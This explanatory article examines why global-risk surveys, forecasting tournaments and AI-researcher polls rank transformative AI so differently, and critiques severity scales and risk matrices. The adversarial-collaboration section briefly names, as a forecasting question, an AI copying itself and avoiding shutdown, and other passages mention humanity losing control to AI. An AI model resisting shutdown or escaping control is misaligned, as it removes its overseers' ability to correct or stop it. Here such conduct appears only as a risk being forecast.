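# Why expert panels on global risk rank transformative AI the way they do

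## The main global-risk surveys and where they place AI

Every year, several large organisations survey leaders and experts and rank the greatest dangers to the world. Artificial intelligence (AI) now appears on all the best-known lists, but its rank varies widely, even within one survey. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) places harm from AI 8th among the risks that respondents thought most likely to cause a global crisis that year. The same panel's severity ratings put it 30th of 33 over two years and 5th over ten. The first ranking is based on vote counts and the other two on average scores, so they do not contradict each other.

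The Forum, a Geneva-based organisation best known for its yearly Davos meeting of political and business leaders, defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm a significant share of world GDP, population or natural resources. The United Nations, which now runs its own survey, similarly defines it in terms of a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and the planet. Neither body attaches a number to "significant".

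Both organisations write for people who set priorities. The Forum wants to help decision-makers balance current crises against longer-term concerns. In its first Global Risk Report, the United Nations (2024) argued that perceptions deserve study alongside technical assessments because perceptions determine how much support a policy gets. According to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a news story on the second UN report, issues that draw less attention often lose funding. A low rank for AI may therefore affect policy support and funding whether or not the panel is right.

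### Perception surveys and forecasts

All the rankings described here come from perception surveys, in which organisers ask respondents how serious they feel a risk to be, without asking for a probability that could later be scored. A forecaster, by contrast, gives the probability that a recognisable event will happen by a fixed date, such as a 10% chance that a new pandemic kills more than ten million people before 2035. After that date, a scorer compares the probability with the outcome. One common penalty, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 10% forecast would receive a penalty of 0.01 if no such pandemic occurred and 0.81 if one did. The average penalty over many questions becomes the forecaster's track record.

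Nobody can check a severity rating against what later happens. If a respondent gives AI a 5 out of 7 for the next two years, nothing that happens by 2028 can show that a 4 would have been more accurate. The organisers acknowledge this limit. The Forum's preface states that the report "does not offer predictions", and allAfrica notes that the UN presents its 2026 findings as a snapshot of perceptions.

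The boundary is less clear in a few of the questions. The Forum's question about the coming year concerns likelihood and has a deadline, so a reader could check in January 2027 whether the top-ranked risk had produced a crisis. But the Forum does not define the "material crisis" it asks about, and a vote for the most likely risk does not show how likely the voter thinks it is. Someone who votes for AI may put its probability at 5% or at 50%. The UN's respondents do rate likelihood directly, on a scale from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 7 ("extremely likely"), but the scale has no percentages attached, so two people who both choose 5 may have quite different probabilities in mind.

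### Transformative AI and catastrophic AI risk

*Transformative AI* is AI that would change the world, for better or worse, about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Catastrophic AI risk* is the chance that AI causes harm above a stated extreme threshold, such as the death of a tenth of humanity or humanity's permanent loss of control.

Neither the Forum's list nor the UN's includes either of these as a separate item. The Forum asks about "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" and the UN about "Negative outcomes of AI and frontier technologies". Both labels are broad enough to cover anything from biased software to the end of civilisation. AI's rank is therefore for harm from AI in general, and a respondent's view of catastrophe affects it only if they had catastrophe in mind when answering.

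The Forum's closest question to the subject is a separate one about the general outlook. Respondents choose among five descriptions, from "calm", with a negligible risk of global catastrophes, to "stormy", with such risks looming. In the latest round, the Forum also asked this question about each category of risk. The World Economic Forum reports that 32% chose one of the two mildest descriptions for technology over the next two years, and 18% did for the next ten. That suggests greater unease about the longer term, but the question sets no threshold for a catastrophe and does not separate AI from other technologies.

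### The Forum's survey

The Global Risks Perception Survey (GRPS) has supplied the Forum's rankings for two decades. For the 2025–2026 round, the Forum surveyed its network in business, academia, government, international organisations and civil society from 12 August to 22 September 2025. It received 1,564 responses and used 1,302. To be included, respondents had to answer at least one question beyond the demographic ones and spend at least two minutes on the form. The Forum also removed repeat submissions, which it detected through browser cookies and, for partial responses, through overlapping IP addresses and demographic answers.

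Respondents worked from a fixed list of 33 risks in five categories (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological). AI was one of six technological risks, along with cyber insecurity, misinformation and disinformation, online harms, censorship and surveillance, and other frontier technologies.

In the opening question, all 1,302 respondents selected the one risk they thought most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026, and the Forum ranked the risks by number of votes. Geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of sanctions, tariffs and similar measures between states, came first with 18%, and armed conflict involving states came second with 14%. AI ranked 8th with 4%, or roughly 50 votes.

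Next, respondents rated the likely impact of each of the 33 risks from 1 (low severity) to 7 (high severity), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. Fewer people reached this part of the survey, with 1,105 rating at least one risk over at least one period. The Forum ranked the risks by their average rating. AI ranked 30th over two years, ahead of only three risks: declining health and well-being, natural disasters unrelated to weather, and harm from other frontier technologies. It ranked 5th over ten years, behind extreme weather, biodiversity loss, critical change to Earth systems, and misinformation and disinformation. No other risk rose as many places between the two rankings.

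The rankings do not use the later parts of the questionnaire, which covered which risks trigger others, which policies might help, and the general outlook. They also exclude two other sources of opinion in the same publication. In the first, the Executive Opinion Survey, more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies identified the most severe threats to their own countries over the next two years. The second is a set of interviews and workshops with 161 experts, which the Forum used for foresight and to support its analysis of the survey data.

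The Forum publishes its report at the start of each year, and as of early December 2026 the January 2026 rankings are its most recent. They are based on answers from August and September 2025, so they don't reflect anything AI developers or governments have done since.

### The United Nations' survey

The UN ran its first survey between February and May 2024. It received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111, of which 83 came from representatives of member states and 1,028 from other stakeholders. Its rules for keeping responses were stricter than the Forum's, and it discarded about 38% of responses, compared with about 17% for the Forum. The UN discarded 511 of its 675 excluded responses because the respondent had completed less than 53% of the questions after the demographic section.

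To compile the list of risks, UN researchers reviewed more than 40 existing risk reports and drew over 100 candidates from them. The Pardee Center for International Futures at the University of Denver then assessed each candidate, including how likely it was to occur by 2050, and UN officials settled on 28 after further consultation. The UN used the specialists' assessments to choose the list, but the ranking is based on the survey respondents' impressions.

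Those respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how likely each risk was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050 and how severe the effects would be if it did. The UN combined the two ratings into a score it calls importance. Climate change inaction came first with 37.2, and space-based events, such as solar storms and asteroid impacts, came last with 23.4. AI and frontier technologies came 17th with 31.0.

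The UN placed AI higher on its agenda than that rank suggests, because it also asked respondents how well multilateral institutions could identify, reduce and mitigate each of five randomly assigned risks. AI and frontier technologies averaged 4.1 out of 7, slightly below the 4.3 average for all risks. The UN then identified eleven "Global Vulnerabilities", including AI, that respondents considered both important and poorly prepared for.

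The second UN report came out on 15 September 2026. The United Nations surveyed 1,300 stakeholders in 155 countries, again about 28 risks. One of the report's key findings is that concern about AI and frontier technologies "rose sharply". Climate change inaction kept first place for importance. In 2024, AI ranked in the top ten in only two regions: Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and North Africa and Western Asia. In 2026, allAfrica reports, AI-related risks also entered the top ten in Europe and North America. Respondents ranked AI and frontier technologies 24th of 28 for how prepared the multilateral system is, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026).

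### The insurers' surveys

Insurers also run yearly surveys, and AI ranks much higher in them. For its latest Risk Barometer, the German insurer Allianz (2026) asked 3,338 risk management experts in 97 countries and territories about the most important corporate concerns for the year ahead. Cyber incidents came first, and AI came second with 32%. AI had ranked 10th a year earlier, and no other risk rose as many places.

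The Allianz survey covers corporate concerns, which are narrower than dangers to the world. Allianz illustrates its AI item with implementation challenges, liability exposures and misinformation, and its respondents pointed mainly to operational failures, legal trouble and damage to reputation. AI ranked second in the survey, yet 44% of respondents saw more benefits than risks from it for their industry, while 19% saw more risks than benefits.

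AI also ranks much higher in the survey than its losses so far would place it. Allianz's *AI Risk*, an article that followed the survey, reports that clearly confirmed AI-related losses remain few, and that AI would not yet be among the most significant causes of loss on claims data alone. The risk managers may still be right, since they were asked to look ahead and claims data cover only past losses.

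The French insurer AXA produces its Future Risks Report with the polling company Ipsos. In the latest edition, Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (October 2026), experts placed AI and big data 1st for the first time, up from 4th in 2025 and ahead of climate change. Members of the public, whom AXA surveys separately, placed it 2nd, up from 7th. Among the experts who counted AI as a top risk, 54% considered it rapidly emerging, and only 9% believed public authorities were well prepared for it.

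AXA (2025) described the expert panel for the previous edition of its survey as insurance specialists who work at the company or belong to its professional networks. According to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025), that panel had 3,595 members, and the survey also included 23,000 citizens and covered 25 risks. In the 2024 edition, respondents ranked their top ten emerging risks by potential impact on society over the next five to ten years, according to Claims Journal's *Climate, Geopolitical Conflict and Cyber Risks Top Concerns in Latest AXA Survey* (2024).

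The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, also publishes regular reports on global catastrophic risks. Invited specialists write the chapters, each on a single risk, and the reports contain no panel ranking to compare with those in the other surveys.

### AI's place compared

| Survey | Panel | Question | Horizon | AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, GRPS 2025–2026 | 1,302 leaders and experts | Which one risk is most likely to present a global crisis? | 2026 | 8th of 33 |
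| Same survey | 1,105 of the same respondents | How severe is the likely impact, from 1 to 7? | Two years | 30th of 33 |
| Same survey | 1,105 of the same respondents | How severe is the likely impact, from 1 to 7? | Ten years | 5th of 33 |
| United Nations, 2024 data | 1,111 stakeholders | How likely and how severe, each from 1 to 7? | To 2050 | 17th of 28, with other frontier technologies |
| United Nations, 2026 report | 1,300 stakeholders | How likely, how severe, how soon, and how ready are institutions? | Respondents estimate the timing | Top ten in Europe and North America; 24th of 28 for preparedness |
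| Allianz, January 2026 | 3,338 risk management experts | What are the most important corporate concerns? | The year ahead | 2nd |
| Ipsos for AXA, October 2026 | Insurance experts (3,595 in 2025) | Which emerging risks could affect society most? (2024 wording) | Five to ten years (2024 wording) | 1st among experts, 2nd among the public |

AI's rank runs from 1st to 30th, and no single column in the table explains the spread. AI seems to rank higher in the Forum's survey when the horizon is longer, and AXA's respondents, who also looked years ahead, put it first. Yet the UN asked about the longest period, and AI ranked only 17th. That result is also the oldest in the table, from the first half of 2024, and it groups AI with other technologies, so the horizon may have mattered less than the date or the label. For 2026, AI ranked 2nd in Allianz's survey, which asked about risks to companies,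 and 8th in the Forum's, which asked about risks to the world.

Most pairs of rows differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell why AI ranks higher in one than in the other. The clearest comparison is between the Forum's two severity lists, which use the same panel, wording and scale but different time horizons. AI's rank differs by 25 places between them.

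## Who sits on the panels

The World Economic Forum weights all respondents equally when it averages their severity ratings, so the groups with the most respondents have the most influence on AI's rank.

### The Forum's respondents

According to the World Economic Forum, 38% of respondents to the 2025–2026 Global Risks Perception Survey (GRPS) came from business, 24% from academia, 13% from civil society, 10% from government, 10% from international organisations and 5% from other bodies. About 56% lived in Europe or Northern America, and 7% lived in Southern Asia, which has roughly a quarter of the world's population. Men made up 60% of the panel, and just over half of the respondents were 50 or older.

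The Forum also recorded each respondent's area of expertise, but its published profile of the panel covers only type of organisation, region, age and gender. Readers cannot tell whether AI specialists made up 1% of the panel or 20%. Type of organisation is a poor substitute for expertise, since an academic may be a computer scientist or a historian.

The published shares cover all 1,302 respondents, and the Forum gives no separate breakdown for the 1,105 who rated severity. If business respondents were more likely to abandon the form, for example, their share of the severity ratings would be below 38%.

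The panel also changes from year to year. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) used 909 responses, so at least 393 of the latest respondents were not among them. AI rose one place in the ten-year ranking between the two editions. A change that small could come from new respondents, without anyone changing their mind.

The World Economic Forum publishes a separate top ten for each type of organisation and each age group, and it reports general agreement among them. The differences it highlights in its commentary concern risks other than AI. Government and business respondents worried more about an economic downturn over the next two years. Over ten years, respondents under 30 ranked biological, chemical or nuclear weapons 10th, while academics gave that place to armed conflict involving states, which includes civil wars and coups.

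However, a top ten is a poor test of whether groups agree about a risk that ranks 30th. If academics had ranked AI 12th over two years and business respondents had ranked it 33rd, AI would be missing from both lists and the two groups would appear to agree.

The Forum's survey of business leaders shows larger differences. AI ranked first in three of the 116 economies and in the top five in 20, and its average rank was as high as 4th in South-Eastern Asia. The executives considered the next two years, the period for which the GRPS panel ranked AI 30th. But they chose five threats to their own country, so the choice of panel does not fully explain the gap between the two surveys. The differences between countries are better evidence of the panel's effect because executives everywhere answered the same question. However, these differences may reflect exposure to AI as well as opinion.

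### The United Nations' respondents

The private sector made up a much smaller share of the panel in the UN's first survey, reported in the *Global Risk Report* (2024). Risk experts and academics made up 39% of the panel, civil society organisations 35%, the private sector 10%, UN staff 8% and member states 7%. Each government could submit one response, and 83 of the 193 did. The UN asked respondents for their fields of expertise but, like the Forum, did not publish their answers.

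AI made the top ten in only two of the UN's seven regions, Eastern and South-Eastern Asia (90 respondents) and Northern Africa and Western Asia (71 respondents), which together supplied 14% of the panel. Europe and Northern America supplied 46% and Sub-Saharan Africa 20%, so AI's overall rank of 17th depends much more on the regions where it ranked lower. The regional lists are less certain than the global one, because in a region with only 71 respondents a few people can move an item into or out of the top ten.

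The second UN survey fits this pattern: AI entered the top ten in Europe and North America. If the mix of regions stayed roughly the same, a rise in concern there would have raised the global score more than an equal rise elsewhere.

### A tournament between specialists and generalists

Neither organisation asks for probabilities or publishes AI specialists' answers separately. The Forecasting Research Institute did both in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022.

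The tournament recruited about 170 people, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). About half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The rest were subject experts, who typically worked on the relevant risks at universities, research laboratories or think tanks.

Participants began by submitting their own forecasts on 59 questions. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups. Later, each superforecaster group merged with an expert group, and the members debated the questions again before submitting new individual forecasts. Since nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, the organisers paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast.

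The tournament counted the death of at least a tenth of humanity as a catastrophe, and a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. The median forecasts for AI come from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, which repeats figures from The Economist. The median forecasts for all causes combined come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).

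| Group | Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | AI | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | AI | 2.1% | 0.38% |
| Experts in all fields | Any | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | Any | 9% | 1% |

The median AI expert thought an AI catastrophe was about six times as likely as the median superforecaster did, and human extinction from AI about eight times as likely. Experts and superforecasters disagreed by more percentage points about AI than about any other risk.

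Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The institute found that even the most active participants seldom changed their minds.

The format may have been partly to blame. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement said the discussions took place in written threads among a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames, and replies often took more than a week. Another commenter cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, which would have left many superforecasters with fewer specialists to argue with.

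### A second attempt at persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up with fewer people and more contact between them. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 people concerned about it did readings and held discussions online and by video call. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were subject experts. All the concerned participants were subject experts, whom the organisers found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger.

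Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to outside events, namely the greater attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

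The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of effort does not explain the result. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely, giving about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100.

The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed mainly about what would happen afterwards, and how quickly. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a steep fall in well-being.

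The organisers also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow the disagreement between the groups. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

The organisers chose these 22 people for their strong disagreement, so their medians can't be taken as the views of specialists or generalists as a whole. The project is more useful as a test of whether the two sides disagree because they have discussed the issue too little, which was apparently not the reason for these participants.

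### Surveys of AI researchers

A questionnaire takes minutes to complete, rather than the months a tournament requires, and can reach far more specialists. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues contacted more than 20,000 researchers who had published on AI, and 15% took part. AI Impacts, the research project behind the survey, counted 2,778 respondents. A forum post by AlexChalk, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), reports that their median probability for extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction was about 5%. AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the data in December 2024 and answers to questions about its methods in October 2025.

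More recent expert opinion comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included questions about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years.

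A 15% response rate is not unusual for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, and they note that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people tend to get about 10%. But the results can still be misleading if the people who answer differ from those who don't, a problem known as non-response bias.

A low response rate could produce a large bias. Suppose 15% of those invited respond, and half of them put the risk at 5% or more. Those respondents make up 7.5% of everyone invited. The true proportion among everyone invited could then be anywhere from 7.5%, if no non-respondents shared their view, to 92.5%, if all of them did. Both extremes are implausible, but researchers cannot rule them out from the survey's answers alone.

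Researchers therefore look for other evidence that respondents resemble non-respondents. Grace and colleagues revealed little about their survey's content in advance, to give people with strong views less reason to opt in. They found no sign of bias large enough to change the results much. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports an earlier survey with a 21% response rate, compared 406 respondents with 399 non-respondents. The two groups differed little in citations, seniority, gender or country. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 20% response rate among 2,652 authors in 2019. In a similar check, 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents were men.

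These checks are reassuring about the characteristics they cover, but none directly measures how worried the non-respondents were about AI, which matters most for an estimate of catastrophic risk. Non-response is even harder to assess for the GRPS, because the Forum reports how many responses it received but not how many people it invited.

Organisers can also introduce bias when they decide whom to invite. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of four groups, conducted in 2012 and 2013. One group came from a philosophy conference whose participants were often critical of bold claims about AI. Another consisted of the 100 most cited living authors in AI, who were older and mostly worked on technical problems. Both groups have a fair claim to expertise, but panels drawn entirely from one or the other could give quite different answers.

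### Are the specialists biased?

Some readers discount the AI experts' forecasts on the grounds that specialists tend to exaggerate the dangers of their own field, and there are good reasons to expect this. People who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, and once they do, their funding, reputation and professional relationships may depend on the danger being real. People who build AI for a living, however, have an incentive to believe it is safe.

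The argument works only if specialists rate AI risk higher than others do, bias causes the difference, and the lower estimates are closer to the truth.

The tournament supports the claim that specialists give higher estimates, but the size of the gap depends on who counts as a specialist. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts who agreed to spend months debating existential risk may also have been unusually inclined to take it seriously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) looked at AI experts more broadly and found that many had limited exposure to basic AI safety concepts, and that those least familiar with the concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A panel of people who build AI could therefore give a lower figure than one made up of people who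 study its dangers.

The evidence that bias explains AI specialists' higher estimates of AI risk is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This looks more like a general difference in outlook than attachment to their own field, which alone would not make AI specialists more worried than others about other dangers. Experts and superforecasters also differ widely on nuclear war. One commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that the experts' median for extinction by nuclear war, 0.55%, was 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%, while the ratio for extinction by AI was 7.9.

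Other results do point to bias, at least among the most worried. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be. The believers' own forecasts were especially extreme for the distant future but not for the near term, where events would soon prove them right or wrong. The researchers suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they are less likely to face an embarrassing correction. The institute also found that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of disaster. However, nobody yet knows how closely skill at predicting opinions is related to skill at predicting disasters over such long periods.

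The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the lower estimates are more accurate. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within about two years, and it is unclear how well their skill carries over to 2100. Even their advantage over experts on short-range questions is in dispute. Commenters in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a forum discussion, argue that the best-known comparison combined the two groups' forecasts by different methods, which may have favoured the superforecasters. On the tournament's own short-range questions, the two groups have so far been about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

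People who are more familiar with AI safety tend to be more concerned about catastrophe. The usual explanation is that specialists rate the risk higher because they know more, but it may also be that people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. If the generalists simply lacked information, months of discussion with specialists should have moved them towards the specialists' view. It did not, even in the smaller project, where the sceptics could explain the other side's case.

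The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups in that project disagreed partly because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which made rapid extinction seem unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. Technical knowledge of AI does not settle which starting point is better, so specialists' higher estimates show neither that they are biased nor that they are right.

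### How the mix of people changes the result

If neither group's estimate is clearly better, the number of specialists on a panel and the way the organisers combine the answers both matter a great deal. Suppose a panel of 100 people estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Among the generalists, 30% answer 1%, 50% answer 2% and 20% answer 5%. Every specialist answers 20%. The table shows how the panel's combined estimate changes as specialists replace generalists, even though nobody changes their mind.

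| Specialists on the panel | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 2% |
| 30 | 7.6% | 2% |
| 40 | 9.4% | 5% |
| 60 | 12.9% | 20% |

Increasing the number of specialists from 10 to 30 nearly doubles the mean. The 70 generalists' answers average 2.3% and the 30 specialists' answers average 20%, so the mean is 0.7 × 2.3% + 0.3 × 20%, or 7.6%. The median stays at 2% because the 50th and 51st answers, ranked from lowest to highest, are still both 2%.

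The median can change with the panel's makeup, rising to 5% with 40 specialists and to 20% once they are in the majority. It can also be too stable. With 30 specialists, it would still be 2% even if they all answered 90%, so anyone concerned about tail risk would miss a serious warning. Publishing each group's median separately, as the tournament did, avoids both problems, whereas a single figure for a mixed panel depends partly on whom the organisers recruited.

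The Forum uses the mean, but a few specialists can move it only so far because ratings run from 1 to 7 and no two can differ by more than six points. If AI specialists rated AI two points higher than everyone else, they would raise its average rating by 0.2 if they made up 10% of the panel and by 0.6 if they made up 30%. Switching to medians would not help the Forum much, because with 33 risks and only seven possible ratings, many would tie.

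## What a severity score and a rank measure

The same panel can rank AI differently depending on what organisers ask it to judge and how they combine the answers. Likelihood is the chance that something happens within a given period, and severity is how much harm it does if it happens. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, so a 10% chance of 1,000 deaths has an expected loss of 100 deaths. A rank shows the order of the risks but not the size of the gaps between them, so the first risk could be slightly worse than the second or a hundred times worse.

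The World Economic Forum asks respondents for the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk, which doesn't separate severity from likelihood. Suppose two respondents agree that AI has a 5% chance of causing a terrible disaster within two years. One considers how bad the disaster would be and answers 7. The other considers how much harm AI will probably do and answers 2. The Forum explains that severity should reflect effects on populations, the economy and environmental resources worldwide, but not whether respondents should account for the 95% chance that the disaster doesn't happen. The United Nations avoided this confusion by asking about likelihood separately and wording the severity question to cover impacts "if they were to occur by 2050".

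### How AI can be both 8th and 30th

AI's two short-term ranks in the latest GRPS come from different ways of counting responses. AI ranked 8th by first-choice votes, with about 52 votes (4%), and 30th by average severity rating. The average gives respondents who see little danger from AI the same weight as those who put it first.

The two methods can produce very different results. Suppose 100 respondents each rate 33 risks and vote for the one they rate highest. Eight of them give risk A a 7, and the other 92 give it a 3. All 100 give risk B a 4. Each of the 92 gives a 6 to one of the other 31 risks, but no risk gets a 6 from more than three people. Every other rating is a 4.

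| Risk | First-choice votes | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3.32 |
| B | 0 | 4.00 |
| Each of the other 31 | 2 or 3 | 4.04 or 4.06 |

Risk A ranks first by votes but last by mean score, which is (8 × 7 + 92 × 3) / 100, or 3.32. Risk B has no votes, but its mean is 0.68 points higher.

Too few people voted for AI in the real survey to raise its average severity score much. Suppose all 52 of them rated its severity 7, and the rest of the 1,105 people who rated severity gave it 3.5 on average. AI's mean would then be 3.66, only 0.16 points higher than if those 52 had also given it 3.5.

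Online harms, such as cyberbullying, had the opposite result. They came 32nd on votes, with less than 1%, but 12th for severity over two years. Pollution came 24th on votes and 9th for severity. Few respondents thought either would cause the next global crisis, yet both had fairly high average severity ratings. AI's 22-place difference between the two rankings is the largest on the list, followed by the 20 places for online harms.

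The counting method may not explain all of the difference between AI's results on the two questions, because the questions also cover different periods and measure different things. A respondent could believe, without contradiction, that AI is the most likely cause of a crisis in 2026 and that the crisis would be mild. Only the full distribution of ratings would show how much of the difference comes from averaging.

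In both rankings, a small difference in votes or scores can also put one risk a whole place above another. If AI had lost half its votes, its share would have fallen to 2%, level with the seven risks ranked 11th to 17th. The Forum's chart shows average severity scores between about 2.5 and 6 for all 33 risks, so neighbouring risks are at most about 0.11 points apart on average. If individual ratings vary by about 1.5 points around the average, a random sample of 1,105 people would have a margin of error of about 0.09 points either way, so chance alone could move a risk by a place or so, even without the panel's other problems.

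### How a seven-point scale hides tail risk

A tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss. A 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people has an expected toll of 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million deaths, which is 80 times the toll of a risk that is certain to kill one million people. But a respondent asked to estimate "likely impact" could reasonably give AI the lower score, because the AI disaster has a 99% chance of not happening and its most likely impact is therefore zero.

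Asking how severe a disaster would be if it happened solves that problem, but the scale still stops at 7. A respondent who gives a 7 to a disaster that kills ten million people can't rate human extinction any higher, even though it would kill 800 times as many.

Other official and academic scales have the same limit. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a pandemic, a national power outage and a failure of the water infrastructure its top impact score, 5 ("catastrophic"). MIT FutureTech, a research group that has surveyed experts on AI risks, defines its severity levels partly by deaths, which makes them much clearer than the Forum's. But its top level covers both "more than a million deaths" and a threat to humanity's existence. Likelihood scales can have a ceiling too. In the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the highest of five likelihood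 scores covers everything above 25%, because all the risks the government assesses this way are relatively unlikely.

One remedy is a logarithmic scale, on which each step is a fixed multiple of the one before. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, found that such scales better separate risks of very different sizes. On a seven-point scale with tenfold steps, for example, 1 could mean fewer than 10,000 deaths, 3 could mean 100,000 to a million, and 7 could mean more than a billion. Extinction would then score higher than a disaster with ten million deaths.

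Averaging the ratings would still hide the most extreme estimates. If the respondents in the earlier example had used this scale, risk A's mean rating of 3.32 would correspond to a toll in the hundreds of thousands. But eight of the 100 respondents expect more than a billion deaths, so the mean expected toll is more than 80 million, which is level 5 or higher. Averaging the ratings is roughly like averaging the number of zeros in each estimate, so it gives little weight to the few people who expect the worst.

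### The UN's importance score

The United Nations appears to calculate its importance scores by multiplying the likelihood and severity ratings. The lowest score was 23.4. Two ratings of up to 7 cannot add up to more than 14, but their product can reach 49.

Multiplying likelihood by severity ratings can rank risks differently than expected loss would. A respondent who sees a 1% chance of extinction by 2050 might rate its likelihood 1 ("extremely unlikely") and its severity 7, for a score of 7. The same person might rate an event that is certain to kill 100,000 people 7 for likelihood and 3 for severity, for a score of 21. The second risk scores three times as high, although the first has an expected death toll 800 times as large.

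The gaps between the UN's scores are also small. In the 2024 survey, a new pandemic ranked 12th with a score of 32.1, five places above AI but only 1.1 points ahead. Average ratings of about 5.57 for both likelihood and severity would produce AI's score. With those averages, AI would have tied with a new pandemic if one respondent in five had rated AI's likelihood one point higher. The risks ranked 11th to 20th all lie within 1.9 points of one another, so AI's exact rank among them means little.

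### The critique of risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each combination has a priority, such as low, medium or high. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) lists the World Economic Forum, the British government and the US military among the organisations that have used them.

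In the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that very different risks can share a cell. In an example by Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study national risk assessments, two risks sit close together in the highest-priority corner even though one has 20 times the expected deaths of the other.

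A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox and colleagues about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the ten-pound spill would get a higher severity rating and so a higher priority. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the weekly spill.

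Cox's most striking finding is that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones. Suppose a company counts a likelihood above 50% as high and a loss above $50 million as high. A risk that is high on one measure gets medium priority, and a risk that is high on neither gets low priority. The company faces three risks:

| Risk | Expected loss | Priority |
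|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing $65 million | $6.5 million | Medium |
| 65% chance of losing $10 million | $6.5 million | Medium |
| 40% chance of losing $35 million | $14 million | Low |

The company would deal with the third risk last, even though it has the largest expected loss. When comparing that risk with either of the others, this order is less accurate than a coin toss, which would be right half the time.

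Global risks may well follow this pattern, since the worst disasters tend to be rare. But the UN's respondents rated climate change inaction and large-scale pollution, two risks at the top of the list, as both very likely and very severe. Cox's worst case therefore may not apply to the UN ranking as a whole, but it could apply to extreme AI outcomes, which would be very severe but which many respondents consider unlikely.

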